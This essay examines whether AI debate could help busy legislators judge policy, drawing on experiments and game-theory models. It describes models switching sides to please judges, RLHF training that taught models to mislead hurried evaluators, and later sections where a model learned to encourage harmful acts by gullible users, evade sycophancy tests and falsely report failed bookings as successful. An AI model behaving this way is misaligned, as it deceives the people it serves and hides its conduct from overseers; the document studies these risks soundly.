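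Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for people with particular beliefs. They gave GPT-4o a profile of each participant, including age, politics and views on COVID-19, and had it judge. After debates, it was right 77.3% of the time when the debaters did not know the profile and 78.5% when they did, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But the profile did not help the model predict what a person would decide. After debates, the model agreed with the matching participant 66.1% of the time with the profile and 67.9% without it. Two judges with accuracies of about 70% and 78% would agree on roughly 61% of claims if their errors were unrelated, so 66.1% is not much better than chance.

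The debaters in that experiment had to defend assigned answers, so knowing the judge's beliefs could change only how they argued. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose which side to defend in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which the answers were consistent. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge whose character was designed to disagree with the model's position, and asked which side it wanted to defend.

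When given a description of the judge, the models often switched from their earlier positions to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched without one. Having an opponent did not reliably keep them consistent, since the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate than in consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy. The models had not been trained on any judge's verdicts for this experiment, but they were instructed to convince the judge and win, which debate training also rewards.

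The experiment does not show whether switching would have helped. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned character and was told to be objective. It found debaters more persuasive when they defended their own earlier positions. So if the debaters had a reason to expect switching to help, it was their own guess about the judge.

The judge also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models argued. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs probably mattered a lot. Another explanation is that one side was easier to defend, as in the dilemma that asks whether a judge should accept a bribe.

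These results are a reason for a committee to assign each adviser a side, even though one of them may then have to defend the weaker case. An adviser that is free to choose can pick the figure most members already believe, and the members may never hear the unpopular one.

### Whether debate helps most where beliefs are wrong

The best evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs is the 2026 experiment on scientific discoveries, in which people with a mistaken general belief gained the most. But people who are mostly wrong also have more room to improve. Their share of wrong answers fell by 30%, compared with 22% for the others, a much smaller difference than in the raw gains. In the COVID-19 experiment, the benefit almost disappeared among people who were confident in their answers.

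The COVID-19 results also give some support to the opposite worry, that two advocates give judges on each side reasons to keep their views. Judges who were wrong were less likely to change their minds when there was an opponent. But the opponent protected correct answers more than wrong ones, so accuracy still rose. The Danish experiments suggest a less favourable balance for politicians, who can find their own reasons to dismiss evidence and do so more when they have to justify themselves. None of those experiments included an opponent who could answer the politicians' objections.

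A debate is most likely to change the verdicts of members who are unsure, so its value to a committee depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a committee of 21 is judging a true claim, which eight members think is 10% likely to be true, eight think is 90% likely and five think is 50% likely. If they all reason perfectly, a debate that favours the truth 4 to 1 persuades the five undecided members, and the committee gets the answer right by 13 to 8. If 11 members start at 10%, the same debate moves them all towards the truth but not past 50%, so the committee still gets the answer wrong.

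## What limited time does to a debate

A committee member who listens to two advisers for ten minutes can usually follow what each one claims, but finding out which claims are true takes longer. A critic saves the member work only if the member spends the available time checking the point the critic disputes.

### Four checks for twenty steps

Suppose the case for the €100 figure has 20 steps, from the price of a heat pump to the emissions of the power stations that will run it. One step is wrong, and that error is enough to overturn the conclusion. A member has time to check only four steps before the vote.

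- If the member picks four steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 4/20, or 20%.
- If an honest critic names the faulty step, one check is enough and the member is nearly certain to find it.
- If a critic lists ten alleged flaws, only one of them real, the chance is 4/10, or 40%.

If a critic makes *n* allegations, one of which is real, and the judge can check *k* of them, the chance of finding the flaw is *k*/*n*, so doubling the number of allegations halves that chance.

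A long list of allegations also hurts a sound case. Suppose a member thinks there is an even chance that the case contains a flaw, and expects the critic's ten allegations to include any flaw that exists. The member checks four of them and finds nothing wrong. This would happen 60% of the time if there were a flaw and always if there were none, so the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 37.5%. If the critic had named a single step and the member had checked it and found no error, almost no doubt would remain. A critic with no real objection therefore benefits from making many allegations, and the word limits in the DeepMind experiment restrained this tactic only during training.

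### Judges that check and judges that summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, measured how much the judge's own checking matters. A model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which treats correct and incorrect solutions as two classes. For each class,

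F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the solutions the judge rightly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there, and FN those it missed. Macro-F1 is the average over the two classes. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

The table shows how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy, and how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked some things themselves.

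| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | None measurable | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | None measurable | 67% | 53% |

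Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated criticism as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise what the critic said rather than check it. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and the same two failed both conditions. When debate did help, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

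The gpt-oss judge is the worrying case for a parliament because it checked much less once a critic had spoken. A busy member might well treat an AI critic as one more witness.

Judges that seem to check a solution may still be deferring to the critic. In a June update that added mathematics to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found gains in five of eight pairings. But the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

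Deferring to these critics was fairly safe, since they were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. One commenter objected that the method was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. A legislator who deferred to a critic trained to win would take a much bigger risk.

Judges did about as well after reading the solution and a single critique as after a full debate with rebuttals. On mathematics, the weakest judge scored 57.5 after a full debate and 62.5 both after a single critique and after seeing only the solution. Dropping the rebuttals would save a committee time, but the proposer's reply is the quickest way for a member to learn that the critic has invented a flaw. In the DeepMind experiment, a rebuttal also made an easily swayed judge more reliable.

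### When nobody can locate the flaw

Even an honest critic may not know which step is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions between people, judged by other people. It found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

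An example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide a false assertion among many true ones. Suppose the debater must defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another claim, A, that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Exactly one assertion is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way. After *d* rounds there are 2^*d* assertions, still with only one false, and a judge who checks *k* of them finds it with probability *k*/2^*d*. Four checks succeed 12.5% of the time after five rounds and about 0.4% of the time after ten. Doubling the judge's time would raise the ten-round figure only to about 0.8%.

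In the heat-pump debate, the critic might know that no similar scheme has come close to €100 a tonne. The proposer answers with 32 individually plausible assumptions that together imply €100. The critic can say that at least one must be wrong, but would need months of research to identify it. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. A member who checks four assumptions will probably find nothing wrong in either case.

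Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. A count of 66 favourable studies can survive a few flawed ones, but an argument that depends on a chain of 32 assumptions fails if any of them is false. Even when a long argument is honest, a member who is 95% sure of each of 20 independent steps should be only about 36% sure that all of them hold.

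Paid workers recruited online also gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. To get judges who were careful but not experts, Barnes and Christiano used a screening test that a parliament can't apply to its members. They accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute points out that obfuscated arguments are still a problem for methods that break a question into smaller ones. Prover-estimator debate, a theoretical design from 2025, aims to reduce this problem, but its mathematical guarantees do not establish how a hurried person would judge such a debate.

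### What readers accept in three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how people judge AI-written arguments under a time limit, with no opposing debater. They trained two models, now long out of date, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people approve of. In this experiment, either a simple test or a reward model trained on human judgments supplied the reward in place of people.

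The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, and would take around 15 minutes to read. Training considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts but barely affected how often the models were correct.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
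|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The trained model defended wrong answers more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote for them. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. But everyone working on the same task had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show how many of the evaluators' mistakes extra time would have prevented.

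Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model was never given the stories, and that the model being trained was given extracts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because that model could not learn to answer correctly, it may have had little to learn except how to sound right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made other corrections, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the version with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluations.

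The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its findings about the readers are less affected, because they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when they had three minutes to decide and the answers came with a fluent argument. Kirchner and colleagues' hurried readers also missed errors in solutions written to deceive, and neither group had a critic to tell them where to look.

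### How legislators spend their time

The most detailed figures on legislators' time come from the United States. Members of the House of Representatives work about 70 hours a week when it is in session, according to the Congressional Management Foundation and SHRM's *Life in Congress* (2013). In Washington, they spend 35% of their time on legislation and policy, 17% on services for constituents, 17% on political and campaign work, and the rest on the media, management and their private lives. Legislation and policy take up about 41% of their working time, once private life is excluded. That leaves at most 29 hours a week for all bills, hearings and votes, and probably less, because the 70 hours include weekends in members' districts. These figures are rough because only 25 members answered the survey, which was conducted in 2011.

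Those hours are also broken up. Members average 15 meetings a day on top of debates and votes, according to SmartBrief's *Managing Congress*. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress* (2017) concluded that members lack the time and resources to understand and deliberate on legislation. The Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reports that only 6% of the senior aides surveyed were "very satisfied" that members had enough of both.

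When time is short, checking a debate's claims is a bigger problem than reading the debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, two debaters wrote at most 600 words between them, which takes two or three minutes to read. But to test the critic's claim that two buyers in five would have bought a heat pump anyway, a member would have to find the study of the older scheme, see who was eligible, and decide whether the figure applies to low-income homes. Four checks like that could easily take a day.

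The people who judged Khan and colleagues' debates had no time limit and reached 88% accuracy. Parrish and colleagues set a three-minute limit and found that debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Wen and colleagues adopted the same limit. The Khan and Parrish experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time.

A member who can't check an argument can follow the party instead. *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* (Kornberg and Whitehead, 2026) reports that a small group of party leaders often writes bills and pushes them quickly to a vote, bypassing committees. The Washington Times (2017) also reported that party leaders had taken over big decisions on issues and strategy. Neither source measured how often members vote without examining a bill. But if most committee members follow their parties' energy spokespeople,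 a debate has to persuade the spokespeople, and the other members' attention matters much less.

### When staff do the checking

Members have staff who could spend that day on the take-up study and divide the work. If five aides each check four of the 20 steps at random, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they split the 20 steps among themselves instead, they are sure to find it. Splitting the steps only works if members trust each other's aides, which is easier when the aides work for the whole committee and not for one party.

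Staff are short of time too. Kornberg and Whitehead note that each House member has been limited to 18 permanent staff since 1975, and that the number of committee staff fell by 35% in the House and 15% in the Senate between 1997 and 2015. Rackey (2026) told Congress that funding for committees, which pays for expert staff, has stagnated well below earlier levels. According to SmartBrief, the average House legislative assistant or policy adviser is 27 and has been in the job for 1.7 years.

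Senior congressional aides have mixed views of their own capacity. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) surveyed 138 senior aides, only 5% of those invited. It found that 81% felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs, and 54% were satisfied that staff had the knowledge and skills to support members. But the share who were very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress had risen by 20 percentage points in a year.

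If aides study the debate and members vote on their advice, the aides are the real deployment judges. This could reduce the mismatch, because a young generalist reading a transcript is more like a paid non-expert judge than like a politician with ten years of speeches on energy bills. But aides may not share the Flemish officials' more even reading of evidence, since they work for a politician and have less independence than civil servants.

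The member still has to accept the aide's conclusion. Suppose an aide who has studied the debate is right 80% of the time, and a member judging alone is right 55% of the time. If the member follows the aide in 70% of cases, whether or not the aide is right, and judges alone in the rest, the member votes for the correct answer 72.5% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 55%). If the member rejects the aide's advice mainly when it is unwelcome, the debate has least effect where the member's own view is most likely to need correcting. An aide who reports only that the critic won gives the member another opinion to weigh. If the aide also identifies the faulty step and the document that exposes it, the member can check that step before voting.

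## What political stakes do to the verdict

A committee member can check the disputed step, agree with the honest adviser, and still vote the other way without making a mistake, because her vote also depends on what she wants and how her voters will react. A debate about the cost per tonne doesn't settle either of those questions.

### Belief, value and vote

After hearing the two advisers, a legislator can state a belief about a fact, such as an 80% chance that the subsidy will cost less than €120 a tonne. She can also make a value judgement, such as that €120 is too much to pay while hospitals are short of money, and she can vote. Only the belief can turn out to be true or false. Legislators who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether hospitals need the money more, and even those who agree on both may vote differently because their constituents differ.

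The judges used in training give a simpler kind of verdict than legislators do. They say whether an answer is correct or which of two answers they prefer, and they lose nothing whichever way they decide.

Suppose a legislator gains 1 if a policy works and loses 1 if it fails, and that supporting it costs her 0.5 with voters in either case. Voting no leaves her at 0. If *p* is her confidence that the policy will work, her expected gain from voting yes is

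*p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.5 = 2*p* − 1.5

This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so if a debate honestly raises her confidence from 50% to 70%, she still votes no. If asked whether the policy would work, she would say it probably would. The proposer would therefore win that debate before a training judge and lose it before her, even though both judges drew the same conclusion from the same evidence.

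If the cost is *c* instead of 0.5, her confidence must exceed (1 + *c*)/2. The last column gives the strength of evidence that would raise it from 50% to that level.

| Cost of supporting the policy | Confidence needed to vote yes | Evidence needed from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (voters like the policy) | 25% | None |
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
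| 1 or more | Never votes yes | No amount is enough |

These figures assume that her vote decides the outcome. If it does so only a quarter of the time, and she cares about the policy's results rather than credit for them, the gain and loss shrink to a quarter. The electoral cost stays the same, because her voters react to how she voted whether or not it changed the outcome. A cost of 0.25 is then enough to rule out a yes vote, however good the evidence. In a large chamber, where a single vote rarely decides the outcome, even a small electoral cost can outweigh strong evidence.

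A debater scored on votes could win this legislator over without any better evidence about the policy. If it persuades her that her political loss from supporting the subsidy would be 0.3 and not 0.5, 70% confidence is enough for her to vote yes. Its opponent gains by persuading her that the loss would be 0.8. Training on votes would therefore reward arguments about polls and the next election. Those arguments may be true, and she may want to hear them, but they have no bearing on the cost per tonne.

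### Rival advocates with evidence they cannot fake

Economists and political scientists have long studied how much a decision-maker can learn from advisers who want a particular decision. In their models, competition between advisers reveals the truth only under certain assumptions, and AI debaters meet some but not all of them.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered advisers who can withhold information but whose information is verifiable. A single adviser may then be enough if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the adviser wants. Suppose a committee knows that the heat-pump industry has commissioned a study of take-up. If the industry's adviser doesn't mention the study, members can assume that the results were bad, so the adviser does better to reveal the results unless they are as bad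 as members would assume. But if members have never heard of the study, they can't infer anything from the adviser's silence.

A second adviser is not generally enough to help an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but Milgrom and Roberts found that one can help when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition between the advisers can then reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to know the subject or see through their strategies. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that at least one adviser want the truth known, whatever it is.

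This is the most encouraging result for debate before busy legislators. In a zero-sum game, any fact that hurts one debater helps the other, so one of them always has a reason to mention it. But the result depends on evidence that neither can fake, and the DeepMind critic sometimes invented quotations. Shared official documents would qualify, but forecasts of take-up or electricity prices would not. At least one debater must also have the information, and two copies of the same model may both be missing the same study.

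Voting also weakens the incentive to disclose evidence. If a study would raise the legislator's confidence that a policy will work from 50% to 70%, but she needs 75% to vote for it, a proposer scored on her vote gains nothing by presenting the study. Without it, she still believes the policy is as likely to fail as to work, and she may rely on that belief when the bill returns with amendments that her voters like.

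### When nobody can check the claims

Many claims in a committee room are what economists call cheap talk, statements that matter only through the decisions they lead to. Gilligan and Krehbiel applied this idea to legislatures in a 1989 model. In it, two committee members know how a policy will turn out, but the full legislature does not. Each member wants a somewhat different policy from the one the legislature would choose if it knew the facts.

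Suppose the only choice is the size of the subsidy. An adviser who wants it slightly larger has a reason to exaggerate the benefits slightly. The legislature expects this and discounts the advice, so it learns less than the adviser knows. The further an adviser's preferred policy is from the legislature's, the less its advice can convey. This prediction is known as the outlier principle. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested the model in a laboratory. Biased advisers still improved the legislature's decisions, and the results gave some support to the outlier principle.

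*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that consulting a second expert after the first adds nothing when both are biased in the same direction, but always helps when they are biased in opposite directions. A single statement from each expert cannot reveal everything, but allowing rebuttals can make full disclosure possible. These results look encouraging for debate, which also has opposed sides and several turns.

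The rules for the final vote also affect how much of its advisers' knowledge a legislature can use. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) compares an open rule, under which the legislature can choose any policy, with a closed rule, under which it must choose between a proposal and the status quo. When the advisers have different interests from one another, the legislature can use everything they know under an open rule, but always loses some of it under a closed rule. On this account, a committee free to set the subsidy at any amount could learn more from its two advisers than one that must accept or reject €500 million.

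These experts care about the policy that results. One who wants a slightly larger subsidy would be unhappy if exaggeration led to an enormous one, and this limits how far it is worth exaggerating. An AI debater rewarded for winning has no such limit. It resembles an adviser with the most extreme preferences possible, and the outlier principle suggests that legislators could learn very little from its claims when they cannot check them.

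In a 1999 draft of his paper on the subject, Battaglini argued that full honesty from advisers is fragile when the choice lies along a single scale. It depends on implausible assumptions about what the decision-maker will believe when the advisers contradict each other. It also breaks down if each adviser has even a tiny chance of being mistaken, and language models are mistaken far more often than that.

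### Opposed advisers and advisers with different concerns

Most policies involve several choices at once, which can make advisers much more useful. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that two experts can then usually reveal everything they know, however far their interests are from the decision-maker's.

Suppose the committee must decide how large the heat-pump grant should be and how strict to make its income test. An industry adviser wants a larger grant than the committee would choose, but agrees with the committee about the income test. A finance ministry adviser wants a stricter test, but agrees with the committee about the size of the grant. The committee should then ask the industry adviser about the income test and the ministry adviser about the grant.

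Neither the industry nor the ministry would lie. The committee's ideal policy is at (0, 0), the industry's is at (1, 0) and the ministry's is at (0, 1), where the first number is the size of the grant and the second is the strictness of the income test. If the industry tells the truth, the outcome is (0, 0), and its squared distance from the industry's ideal is 1. If the industry lies about the income test and shifts it by *e*, the squared distance grows to 1 + *e*², so the outcome is further from what the industry wants. The same is true for the ministry if it lies about the grant.

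Each adviser can also be biased on both choices. The committee then asks each adviser only about the direction at right angles to that adviser's bias. This works as long as the two advisers' ideal points and the committee's do not all lie on one line.

Debaters in a zero-sum game fail that condition. They are like an industry adviser at (1, 0) and an opponent at (−1, 0). The committee can trust both about the income test, where they want what it wants, but neither about the size of the grant, which they are arguing over. Complete opposition helps when the evidence is verifiable, but Battaglini's method needs advisers who care about different things. When nobody can check the forecasts, a committee might therefore learn more from advisers with different concerns than from one who supports the subsidy and one who opposes it.

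Battaglini's real-world example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. According to Austen-Smith, whose account Battaglini quotes, supporters of tighter rules presented much evidence on health and the environment and almost ignored the economy. Their opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. Both sides were strongly biased and chose their data strategically, but the House still learned a good deal. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what the House would have learned from other advisers.

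Real advocates can also decide not to take part. Austen-Smith and Wright modelled two groups competing for one legislator's vote, each of which decides whether to acquire information and lobby. Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, corrected a flaw in their analysis but confirmed the main conclusion that legislators often hear from only one group, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage. A live AI debate would always supply both sides, which is an improvement for a legislator who would otherwise hear only one. But a group's decision to spend money on lobbying can suggest that it has evidence to offer, while an AI debater's participation gives no such signal because it argues every case it is given.

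### Whether information changes what politicians do

The models assume that information can change a vote. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested this in a US state legislature. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans Caucus arranged briefings with 76 legislators and held 74 of them face to face. Each briefing covered four bills, chosen at random from 16 on veterans' affairs, and explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support.

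Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had been briefed and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated the effect at 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.4. This is a large increase relative to the 8.1% rate without a briefing, but it means a briefing produced a new cosponsor only about one time in 20.

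The effect was greatest among legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. Zelizer (2018) notes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version of the experiment, that information therefore polarised positions. The voting threshold explains how this can happen even when everyone learns the same amount. If legislators need to be 75% confident to support a bill, a briefing that raises confidence by 10 points changes the position of a legislator at 70% but not of one at 40%. The experiment recorded only public positions, so it cannot show how much beliefs changed among legislators whose positions stayed the same.

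One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefing on it was critical.

| Position on the flawed bill | Not briefed | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored it | 78% | 62% |
| Voted for it | 93% | 76% |

Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators responded to a bill's flaws, but only about 21 of them had been briefed on this bill, judging from the published rates, and Zelizer singled it out after the fact. The sponsor had also corrected the flaw before the floor vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have voted against the bill because of a flaw it no longer had. In a debate, the proposer could likewise keep losing votes over a critic's objection after dealing with it.

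Who supplies the information seems to matter as much as the information itself. In the same legislature a year later, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators, and the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that the staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the bills involved. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he knew the legislators well and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

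Three more experiments in another state also found no effect from lobbyists. These are weaker evidence because the lobbyists mostly sent emails about university funding and the researchers counted supportive tweets. In one of the three, no legislator tweeted. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates.

A debate-trained adviser has been rewarded for winning, so it is more like the campaigner than the staffer. Members who know this might discount both advisers. But none of the lobbyists faced an opponent who could correct them, so members might trust an AI adviser more if they expected its rival to expose any false claim.

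*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) separates beliefs from actions more clearly, using experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and updated their beliefs when they heard them. They valued larger studies more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In another, telling mayors about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

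That is a substantial effect on what governments did. But the researchers chose a simple and effective policy, and a reminder letter is unlikely to lose a mayor many votes. A mayor can also act on a finding directly, while a committee member has to win over colleagues. For the heat-pump subsidy, the Brazilian results give more reason to expect members' beliefs to change than their votes.

Pressure from constituents can affect votes too. In Michigan, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill, and *Call Your Legislator* reports a substantial effect on how they voted. A legislator may learn useful facts from such contact, but she also learns how supporting the bill would hurt her politically. Training a debater on votes would encourage it to supply that kind of message.

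### Why something to lose could make better judges

Political stakes may also make legislators more careful than paid judges. A legislator's vote goes on the public record, and the opposing party has years to compare the promised €100 a tonne with the actual cost. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, found some of their paid online judges inattentive.

The legislator in the earlier example has a good reason to investigate. Supporting the policy lowers her payoff by 0.5, so at 70% confidence she votes no and gets 0. If she could find out whether the policy works, she would vote yes in the 70% of cases where it does and gain 0.5 each time, an average of 0.35. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.35 in effort to her, but nothing to a reader who is paid a flat fee and has no stake in the policy.

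A legislator has no reason to check the arguments when the political stakes are too high. If a policy that works is worth 1 to her but supporting it loses her 1.2 with voters, she is 0.2 worse off voting for it even when it is certain to work. Nothing she learned could change her vote, so she gains nothing by checking. Political stakes therefore encourage care only among legislators whose votes are still open.

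Public accountability can also make legislators more cautious without making them more accurate. If voters punish a visible failure so severely that a legislator's loss from it doubles from 1 to 2, her threshold rises from 75% to about 83%. She would then reject a policy she is 80% confident will work. The proposer's honest case fails again, this time because of a penalty meant to make legislators careful.

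Legislators seem to take some public positions seriously. Zelizer quotes the former senator Richard Lugar, who called sponsorships and cosponsorships "very carefully considered declarations" of where a legislator stands, while saying that votes often depend on parliamentary circumstances. But a public record alone does not ensure careful judgment. In 1971, the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". A member had introduced it as a prank on his colleagues, and with nothing depending on the vote, nobody checked it.

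Contact with the other party may be a better safeguard. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan group of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Members were normally less likely to support the other party's bills than their ideology alone would predict. Discussion nearly eliminated that gap. It increased both cosponsorship and votes for the selected bills, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. The reason is unclear, and the experiment did not establish whether the bills deserved the extra support, but the members were real legislators taking public positions.

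## How debaters could come to tailor their arguments to legislators

A legislator's party, votes and speeches are public, so an AI debater could have much information about her before the debate starts. It could use that information to explain the evidence in terms she understands, or to identify the misleading claim she is most likely to accept.

Debaters could start tailoring their arguments to legislators without further training, if a finished model identifies its audience and uses what it has already learned about persuasion. Legislators' reactions could also lead to tailoring by influencing later training or decisions about which product to keep.

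### Recognition and feedback

A model can identify its audience from a prompt that names the committee, from the public record if it has search access, or from members' questions. A member who asks why the ministry's estimates always turn out too low reveals that she distrusts the ministry. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models often switched sides after reading only a description of the judge.

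A model trained to debate before paid judges gets little practice at targeting individuals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When it knows something about its users, it can learn to exploit their individual weaknesses. They make an exception for annotators who converse with the model, since their messages reveal something about them. Judges who question the debaters during training would also reveal something about themselves.

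Feedback could come from members' votes, the ratings they give after a debate, or a parliament's decision to renew a contract. A developer could use any of these as a training reward. It could also keep the version that members rate highest, without changing the model's weights. Reedi and colleagues' contest between written instructions worked this way, and deception won in one run.

### A committee that rewards honesty and deception

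Suppose half of the heat-pump committee wants a careful estimate and the other half has campaigned for the subsidy. Members hear the debate in separate briefings, and the proposer always faces an honest critic. The proposer can argue honestly, giving the full range of €100 to €170 a tonne, or mislead members by claiming a single figure of €100. The win rates below are invented.

| How the proposer argues | Wins before cautious members | Wins before campaigners | Average |
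|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 80% | 35% | 57.5% |
| Misleadingly to everyone | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Honestly to cautious members, misleadingly to campaigners | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |

A proposer does best by being honest if it has to argue the same way to everyone, but if it can tell the two halves of its audience apart, it gains another 10 points by misleading the campaigners, even when an honest critic is present.

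A developer might hope to remove this incentive by training on the average judge, with verdicts from both halves counting equally. That works if the proposer can't tell who is judging. If it can, it doesn't need a single way of arguing that does well on average, because it can choose the best one for each judge. For any group of judges,

average of the best win rates before each judge ≥ best average win rate from one way of arguing

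The two sides are equal only if the same way of arguing is best before every judge. Here they are 67.5% and 57.5%. Adding more judges of both types to training makes the averages more precise but does not change the gap.

The proposer doesn't have to recognise members perfectly. If it guesses a member's half correctly with probability *q*, and argues accordingly, its win rate is

½[80*q* + 25(1 − *q*)] + ½[55*q* + 35(1 − *q*)] = 30 + 37.5*q* percent

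This exceeds 57.5% once *q* is above about 73%. A member's voting record on energy would probably allow better guesses than that. Below 73%, the losses from wrong guesses outweigh the gains from right ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 study of donation appeals, provides some evidence that wrong guesses also reduce persuasion with real audiences. It found that appeals personalised for the wrong recipient persuaded people less than generic ones.

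The incentive shrinks as fewer members reward deception. If campaigners made up only 2% of the audience, recognising them would raise the average win rate by 0.4 points. Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that debaters could still learn to exploit a gain that small during training.

### Training on audiences that reward the wrong thing

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now well out of date, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as steal or take drugs. Most users' profiles suggested they were independent. A few users' profiles suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the therapist, and the researchers had these users reward encouragement.

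Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could learn to recognise these users from other traits even if their profiles did not call them gullible. In another setting, where all users rewarded agreement, the model inferred their political opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

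Attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training made little difference to the therapist, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped a booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. When only 2% of the therapist's users were exploitable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the therapist and the original model.

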